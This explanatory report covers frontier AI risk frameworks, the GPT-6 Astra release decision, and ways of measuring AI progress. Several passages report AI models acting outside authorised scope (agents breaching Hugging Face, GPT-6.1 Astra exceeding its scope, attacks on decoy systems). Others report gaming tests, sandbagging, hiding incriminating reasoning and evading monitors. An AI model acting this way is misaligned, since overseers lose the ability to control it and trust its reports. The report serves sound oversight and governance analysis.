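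These criteria keep the list short enough to work on, but they exclude harms that build up slowly. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through other policies. Google DeepMind's framework still covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI also tracks nuclear weapons less closely, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information. That limit doesn't reduce the danger, but it is a good reason to work with the government, as OpenAI proposes.

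The next step is to build a threat model, a description of who could do what with the AI and how harm would follow. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September 2026, OpenAI considered three disasters: a program that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on industrial control systems, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff asked whether the model would reduce the expertise, time or money an attacker would need for each one. They also considered attacks the model might begin by itself.

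Evaluators should use a threat model to decide what to test. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and tests whether a model can give useful help at each one. If most novices fail because they can't troubleshoot in the laboratory, a model's ability to troubleshoot matters much more than its textbook knowledge.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

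A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold concerns how much harm to expect once safeguards are in place. Setting a risk threshold makes it possible to check a company's risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk it is willing to accept.

A model can be past a capability threshold and still below the risk threshold, for instance if it can write dangerous exploits but only a few vetted defenders can use it. Conversely, a model slightly below every capability threshold might pose an unacceptable risk if its developer released the weights and millions of people could remove its safeguards.

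OpenAI's capability thresholds are fairly specific. A model reaches the "High" cyber level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's risk tolerance is much vaguer, because the framework says safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure for this.

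Google DeepMind ties capabilities to harm more closely. It works out how a model could cause severe harm, then sets its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at the minimum abilities the model would need. A model reaches one of these levels when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with weapons of mass destruction to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". This test is more directly related to severe harm than whether a model can exploit a security flaw, but it is harder to carry out.

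The usual measure of risk is expected harm:

expected harm = probability × severity.

Take a computer worm that would do $20 billion in damage (all the numbers here are illustrative). Without the new model, there is a 2% chance that criminals will release such a worm this year. If they had unrestricted access to the model, the chance would be 5%. The model therefore adds

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

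to the expected harm. If safeguards remove 90% of that, the residual risk is $60 million, and a company with a risk threshold of $100 million could release the model. If they remove only 80%, the residual risk is $120 million and it couldn't.

Nobody knows these inputs this precisely. Suppose the model adds between 0.5 and 10 percentage points, and the safeguards remove between 70% and 95% of the addition. The residual risk is then between $5 million and $600 million. We can't estimate the probability from a long record of attacks with models this capable, because none exists, and attackers change their methods once they meet a safeguard. Rare disasters can also dominate the result. A one-in-10,000 chance of $2 trillion in damage adds $200 million to the expected harm, more than three times the $60 million above, and no ordinary test could distinguish that chance from zero.

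The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumptions the decision depends on. Here, the decision depends on whether the safeguards stop 80% or 90% of the added risk, which the company can at least investigate. But in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes the world's risk-management frameworks as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

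The choice of threshold isn't purely technical either. The worm's $20 billion in damage is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although it is 20 times what California's law counts as catastrophic. OpenAI notes that its safety work also covers many smaller harms. But most of the people who would bear the damage have no say in what the company tolerates, which is a reason for a legislature or regulator to set the limit.

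### Testing the model and its safeguards

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model. Testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, so they use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because somebody may later find a better way to use it. Only seven of the 12 policies in METR's comparison include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities.

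Setting the threshold scores takes a lot of judgement. In one biology test, a model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. OpenAI chose the threshold for this test using a statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls the approach preliminary. It retired another biology test partly because some versions of the model had used a variable name in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to expect.

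OpenAI separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's or user's intentions. To stop malicious users, a company can train the model to refuse, monitor how people use it, or restrict access to people it trusts. To guard against a misaligned model, it can take measures such as limiting the model's internet access or having a second AI system monitor it.

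Safeguards are much weaker if they fail on the same attacks. If a model's refusals miss 10% of attacks and a monitor also misses 10%, only 1% get past both when the failures are independent, but up to 10% do when the failures overlap. This is why OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers that screen its output.

### Making the safety case

A safety case brings the evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the developer responsible for the argument and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

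A safety case for a model that is good at hacking might make these claims:

1. Malicious users rarely get useful help, because the model refuses and filters block what it lets through.
2. The company catches those who do get help before they can finish an attack.
3. People with fuller access are who they claim to be, and nobody else can use their accounts.
4. The model doesn't attack anything without authorisation, and monitors would stop it if it tried.
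5. The risk that remains is below the company's threshold.

A critic can then challenge a specific part of the argument. For example, evidence that the company usually bans hackers within a day doesn't support the second claim if an attack takes an hour.

Developers could once more easily argue that their models weren't capable enough to do serious damage. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had so far made it confident that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracks. Once a model passes a capability threshold, that argument no longer holds, and the company has to show that its safeguards work against people trying to defeat them. OpenAI's "Safeguards Report" is close to a safety case. It matches each route to harm with safeguards, gives evidence that they work, assesses the remaining risk and notes the limitations of the evidence.

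The argument can also stop being true after release. OpenAI therefore suggests tracking how quickly it fixes new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). It also promises to re-examine its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working, and it reviews the framework at least once a year.

### Who decides, challenges and audits

A company can divide responsibility for these steps among four parties:

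- The risk owner is the executive responsible for the model, who makes the decision and answers for it.
- The risk function is a separate team that challenges the owner's estimates and can take a disagreement to the board.
- Internal audit checks whether both of them followed the rules, and reports to the board.
- The board sets the company's risk tolerance and can overrule the executives.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders handles much of the risk function's work, reviewing test results and safeguards and recommending what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

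This makes it clear who is responsible, but the group is in a weak position to challenge leadership. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group. A member who repeatedly recommends delay might not be reappointed. The board is the real check, but its committee could use its power well only if it heard about disagreements before a launch. It would be better if the group's recommendation went to the board automatically whenever the chief executive rejected it.

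Internal audit is the least developed of the four. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds that developers commission outside tests of particular models and safeguards, but finds little evidence that anyone checks a company's wider governance or its compliance with its own framework. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, but lets them decide how to organise it.

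Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit: of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they go out of date fastest and interfere most with launches. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but an auditor could approve a company's committees even though its monitoring doesn't work. They cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days, so an annual audit could easily miss a model's entire development. They favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists, which limits how many people see secrets. They acknowledge that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founder.

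An audit of systems can find faults that a test of the model would miss. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it hadn't previously monitored all of the training and other work in which its models used tools, and had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. An internal auditor with a list of all these jobs could have pointed out the gap before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

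### The Astra decision

The release of GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the rules for OpenAI's highest level of danger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights and began monitoring all its work as an agent. It also paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

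The Preparedness Framework, as written, is stricter than that. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet found Astra to be Critical, and that it specified stricter controls immediately. That is a fair reading, but it exposes a weakness in the rule, because OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards to resume development and decides for itself whether they meet the standard.

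OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Under its new monitoring rules, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The breach and the Astra results came within weeks of each other, so it's hard to know how much of this OpenAI would have done because of the framework alone.

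On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the threshold. The strongest evidence came from trials in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and broke out of its protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

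The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and a company that wanted to avoid triggering it could have argued that a browser and an operating system weren't many. To its credit, OpenAI took the more cautious reading.

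It began a public release of Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The case for release relied on several layers of protection:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- OpenAI limited advanced hacking abilities to approved testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit with the ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.
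- A monitor read the model's reasoning and actions, and could stop work that seemed unauthorised.

The second layer matters because someone who stole an approved account could get around most of the restrictions on writing exploits. The third layer can be evaded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. The monitor also runs while the model is working, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

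OpenAI replies that Astra is less inclined to misbehave. In tests based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack decoy systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model will be reliable in other settings, a caution that should have been in the safety case from the start.

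Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September don't mention a new version, so it seems to have made its first Critical decision without that update, under rules it already considered too narrow.

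### Why GPT-6.1 Astra was different

Later in September, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI managed Astra's danger largely by controlling who could use its hacking abilities. Access controls do little about a model that exceeds its instructions, because it may do so for a vetted security engineer as easily as for a criminal. A capability threshold wouldn't detect the problem either, since two models with the same abilities can use them differently. In a safety case, GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour would undermine the claim that the model doesn't act without authorisation. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is some evidence that the company will give up a planned launch when such a claim fails.

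Nearly everything known about the two decisions comes from OpenAI or reporters' sources. The full Safeguards Report for Astra is internal, partly because publishing it would help attackers, so the public has only a summary. Documents like these show what a company intends, when it announced something and which reasons it will defend publicly, but not whether the advisory group objected, what evidence the company left out, or whether its leaders would have delayed the launch for another six months if the safeguards had tested badly.

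### How binding the frameworks are

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks, and its history shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise. The 2023 version defined "AI Safety Levels", which specified the safeguards needed for models of a given capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

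Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports with provisions for external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and described the policy as voluntary.

Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company also argued that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that the company wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the race argument again. A company that stops alone may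 also lose the revenue that pays for its safety research.

Critics reply that a promise to pause only matters if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. He asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" One critic in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic's employees never described the pledge as depending on what other companies did, and argues that the policy could have included that condition if it had existed.

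The critics have the stronger argument about the promise, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and could have foreseen that they might not follow its example. Keeping the promise may still have been the wrong choice, since pausing alone could have done more harm than good. But if Anthropic is right about competition, no company's promise to pause alone is reliable, which strengthens the case for a rule that binds all of them.

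Anthropic has since issued three more versions, on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision may make sense when the technology changes this quickly, but anyone relying on a particular clause has to keep checking that it's still there.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are better than none, but they still let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

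California's SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force, but how much depends on which document the law covers. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires. If a court decided that SB 53 makes only the newer document binding, promises found only in the Preparedness Framework would remain voluntary.

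OpenAI accepts that voluntary commitments aren't enough. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to require annual outside audits and, eventually, a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The government's testers could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a launch, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The developer would still make the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes that decision, subject to the board.

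## Measurements of AI progress

Capability thresholds and emergency powers only work if somebody notices in time that a model has become dangerous. This requires tracking what AI systems can do, their inputs (above all computing power), how much of AI research they now do, and how people use them and are harmed by them.

### An early proposal for government monitoring

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI progress, partly so that officials would learn to analyse the technology. They modelled their proposal on a 2019 test by the US standards agency NIST, which examined more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups than for others. They wanted to replace such occasional audits with continuous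 measurement.

They predicted that if governments didn't do this, officials would be caught by surprise and legislate in a hurry, and private companies would probably fund measurement that suited their interests. They were partly right. Companies and nonprofits now produce most of the best-known figures, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an important exception.

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out giving governments more access than an ordinary customer has. That limit was reasonable when the main worry was products already on sale. Customer-level access would now leave out the most capable models, which developers use internally before releasing them.

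Use and harm are still the hardest of the four to measure. Xavier notes that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents reported in the media, and that coverage varies a lot by theme and over time. A rise in reported deepfake fraud could mean that fraud has increased or that journalists are covering it more. Officials can use such counts to spot a problem but not to estimate its size.

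### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. According to its summary of the paper (2025), METR chose task length as the measure because AI agents seemed to have most of the skills needed for single steps but struggled to string many steps together.

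Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the method, which has four steps:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds' work to many hours'.
2. People with the relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. The AI model attempts each task about eight times, with tools that let it work as an agent.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the model's chance of success depends on the logarithm of the human time.

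The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from 10 minutes to 20 reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at different levels of reliability

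On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. David Rein, who helped develop the method, discusses the first figure, given as "4 hours and 50 minutes", in an episode of the podcast AXRP (2026).

These two figures determine the whole curve. The rest of this calculation is arithmetic and not a result that METR published. At 80%, the model succeeds four times for every failure, so (289/27)^k = 4 and k is about 0.585. At 95%, it succeeds 19 times for every failure, so the horizon is

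289 / 19^(1/0.585) ≈ 2 minutes.

At 99%, the horizon would be about seven seconds. If mistakes are expensive, the two-minute figure is closer to what matters than the five-hour horizon, which might lead a manager to think it safe to hand over an afternoon's work.

Extrapolating this far is risky because it depends on the curve having the right shape. Fithian's reanalysis suggests that the standard curve fits badly between 2 and 30 minutes, the range this calculation crosses. High reliability is also hard to measure. If 3% of the short tasks have faulty scoring that rejects correct answers, no model can reliably exceed 97%.

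Even the 50% figure is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### The main series

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 previously measured models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320.

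The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. AISI measures cyber ability separately, and Anthropic rates how much of its own research is led by its Claude models.

| Series | Readings | Trend |
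| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, 50% time horizon | GPT-4 (March 2023): 3.5 minutes; GPT-5 (August 2025): 214 minutes; Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026): about 12 hours; Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026): at least 16 hours | Doubling every 89 days since 2024 in the January 2026 table; about every four months in later estimates |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-4 (March 2023): 125.8; o1 (December 2024): 142.3; GPT-5 (August 2025): 150; GPT-6 Astra (September 2026): 167 | About 14 points a year since September 2024 |
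| AISI, cyber tasks | Success on apprentice-level tasks: about 10% in early 2024, 50% in 2025 | Task length doubling about every eight months as of December 2025; newer models ahead of the trend by May 2026 |
| Anthropic, share of AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026; 26% in August 2026 | Too few readings for a trend |

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in annual growth. A horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. The average doubling time since 2019, about 196 days, gives less than fourfold growth.

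The first two series agree fairly well. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both series rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

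In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that anyone can say how fast AI is improving. Nobody has shown that ten points on a capability index represent the same improvement at the bottom as at the top, whereas a degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. If points get easier to earn near the top, steady progress will look like acceleration. This objection doesn't affect the claim that a newer model can do something an older one couldn't, so regulators should prefer thresholds based on specific abilities over those based on the speed of progress.

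### Training compute

Compute is the easiest input to count. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations for each parameter and each token (a fragment of a word). A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

just above the cut-off in the American state laws.

A developer can calculate the amount of computation needed to train a model before training starts, when the model can't yet be tested. Outsiders can also check the figure roughly against the developer's chips and electricity use. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends that companies report their hardware stocks for this reason, along with capabilities and incidents.

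Training compute is becoming a less precise guide to how dangerous a model is. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The same model can be much more capable for a customer who pays for more computing time. Training methods are also becoming more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss it. As chips got cheaper, a growing number of unremarkable models would also cross the threshold.

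Infobae reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain why Anthropic's models had recently started improving more quickly. If METR is right, a regulator who watched only compute would have missed the change. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Either way, a compute threshold can help regulators decide which models to test, but it can't replace the tests.

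### Measuring the automation of AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time available for every safeguard. This capability is also the hardest to observe from outside, because the research happens inside companies.

Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) provides a more concrete measure by estimating how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, which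 would distort the trend.

Spending on agents shows how much researchers value them. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. These figures measure effort rather than results. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa points out that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common. Also, if half of a researcher's work isn't coding and can't go faster, even instant code can at most double their output.

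Staff estimates are even less reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. METR had already criticised the company's use of surveys in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that the underlying survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

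METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because assignment was random, this difference is unlikely to be due to better researchers choosing the better model. But the pilot covers only one task, which is easy to score, and it compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

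### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined several kinds of evidence, the most important being Anthropic's own capability index. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very unsure of that share. The index could exaggerate the change for either of two reasons that METR acknowledged: it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

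The estimate depended on unreleased models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR's data included three that were stronger than any Anthropic had on sale. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That is much harder to argue when the internal models are included. Everyone who relies on public data, including most governments, is therefore likely to detect an acceleration late.

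Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own development work more thoroughly. In August, it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and thought the models had reached it.

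The measurement can't settle whether the threshold of 2 was crossed, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic published no rule with the threshold for handling a result this uncertain. The company could wait for proof, which might take months, or treat a plausible crossing as a real one. Treating it as real makes sense when the response is better security, which is worth having anyway, but makes less sense when the response is to stop training.

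### Tests that models outgrow or cheat

A test can measure the limits of the best models only if it includes tasks they fail. METR first estimated a time horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because few of the tasks were long enough to show the model's limit. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. METR now calls estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

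Longer tasks take a lot of expert time to prepare. If METR wanted three skilled people to attempt each of 20 two-week tasks, the work would take 4,800 hours, or more than two years for one person. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the new tasks might be useful for only a year or so. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Computers can't mark such tasks, so the scores depend on which human judges METR chooses.

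Models also cheat, for instance by finding the expected answer in the test environment or tampering with the scoring. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Neither figure is obviously right. Cheating doesn't show that a model can do the task, but it can take considerable skill of a kind that worries people.

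### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises it is being tested can also behave differently as a result. It might hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow its instructions more carefully than it otherwise would. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

Evaluators could greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if it can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks but never when it knows it is being tested, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Evaluators would then see it misbehave about 1% of the time. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

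Researchers can partly address the problem of models recognising tests by building tests from records of real use, checking the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic tried suppressing this activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. None of these methods can establish that a model did not recognise a test, so a regulator should give more weight to a bad result than to a good one. For example, building a working exploit demonstrates that a model has the ability, but a model that doesn't build one may not have tried.

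### Benchmarks and real work

Sceptics think the main charts exaggerate what AI can do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic. In the internal data that Naam draws on, the longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Projections from the ECI are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Part of this gap arises because METR's figures reflect how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, while someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. The rest probably comes from vague instructions and other complications that benchmark designers remove. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest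 scores on Epoch's index.

On whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. Fitting METR's kind of curve to its two success rates for each month, and placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
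| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Each curve rests on only two data points, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data, so this is suggestive at best. If the difference is real, it would explain why people who look at the same company's numbers disagree. Which horizon matters depends on the danger. An employer needs reliability, but a hacker who can try a thousand times may be satisfied with a model that usually fails.

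### What adequate monitoring would add

METR could examine Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic invited it. A legal right of access would let a regulator see unredacted evidence whenever it chose. *The Closing Window* also calls for whistleblower protection because, without some view into development, a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, and the draft bills in Congress include related disclosures about the compute used to automate AI research.

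Companies would also have to report the same measurements. Anthropic publishes the share of research that Claude leads, and OpenAI publishes success rates by task length. Nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more of its research. A regulator could require both to report success rates on a common set of tasks, the compute their agents use, and results for their best internal model. An outside body could check a sample of the figures. Companies would object that publishing them reveals secrets to rivals, which is a reason to send the full figures to the regulator and publish less.

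Somebody has to decide in advance what action each test result will require. For example, if a model scores above a certain level on a hacking test, the developer might have to restrict the model's network access within a day and bring in outside testers within a week. Without such a rule, better measurements may only lead to more argument while development continues.

### An early-warning system modelled on banking

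*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes one of the more detailed systems for linking measurements to responses. It borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which make banks with riskier assets hold more capital. Under Mehta's proposal, companies with riskier internal models would face tighter controls, and a government coordinator would watch for dangers building up at several companies at once. Company staff, contractors and independent researchers would report dangerous findings to the coordinator, which would pass them to expert groups with plans already prepared.

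Three metrics would determine how strict the controls are:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, meaning how many systems and users it could affect. Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours adds up the time experts have spent attacking the model, and gives more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access.
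- The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

In Mehta's example, a company uses a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations as a research agent. Multiplying that figure by the model's autonomy (0.7) and reach (0.15) gives a compute at risk of 3.15 × 10^25, below the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed too little to confirm those values, so the coordinator uses the upper ends of their ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, which raises the result to 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the model in the top tier. The model has also had only 588 weighted hours of testing, against a minimum of 1,000, and scores 0.62 for robustness, against a minimum of 0.75. The company must therefore isolate the model from most networks, stop it writing to production systems, add no new users and pay for an independent evaluation.

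Mehta chose all these thresholds for illustration, and nobody has tried the system. One problem is that the coordinator would score autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, their scores wouldn't change, even though the system is meant to detect dangers that build up across the industry. Mehta's separate index of capability surges would partly compensate, because it also uses benchmark trends and tests for dangerous abilities.

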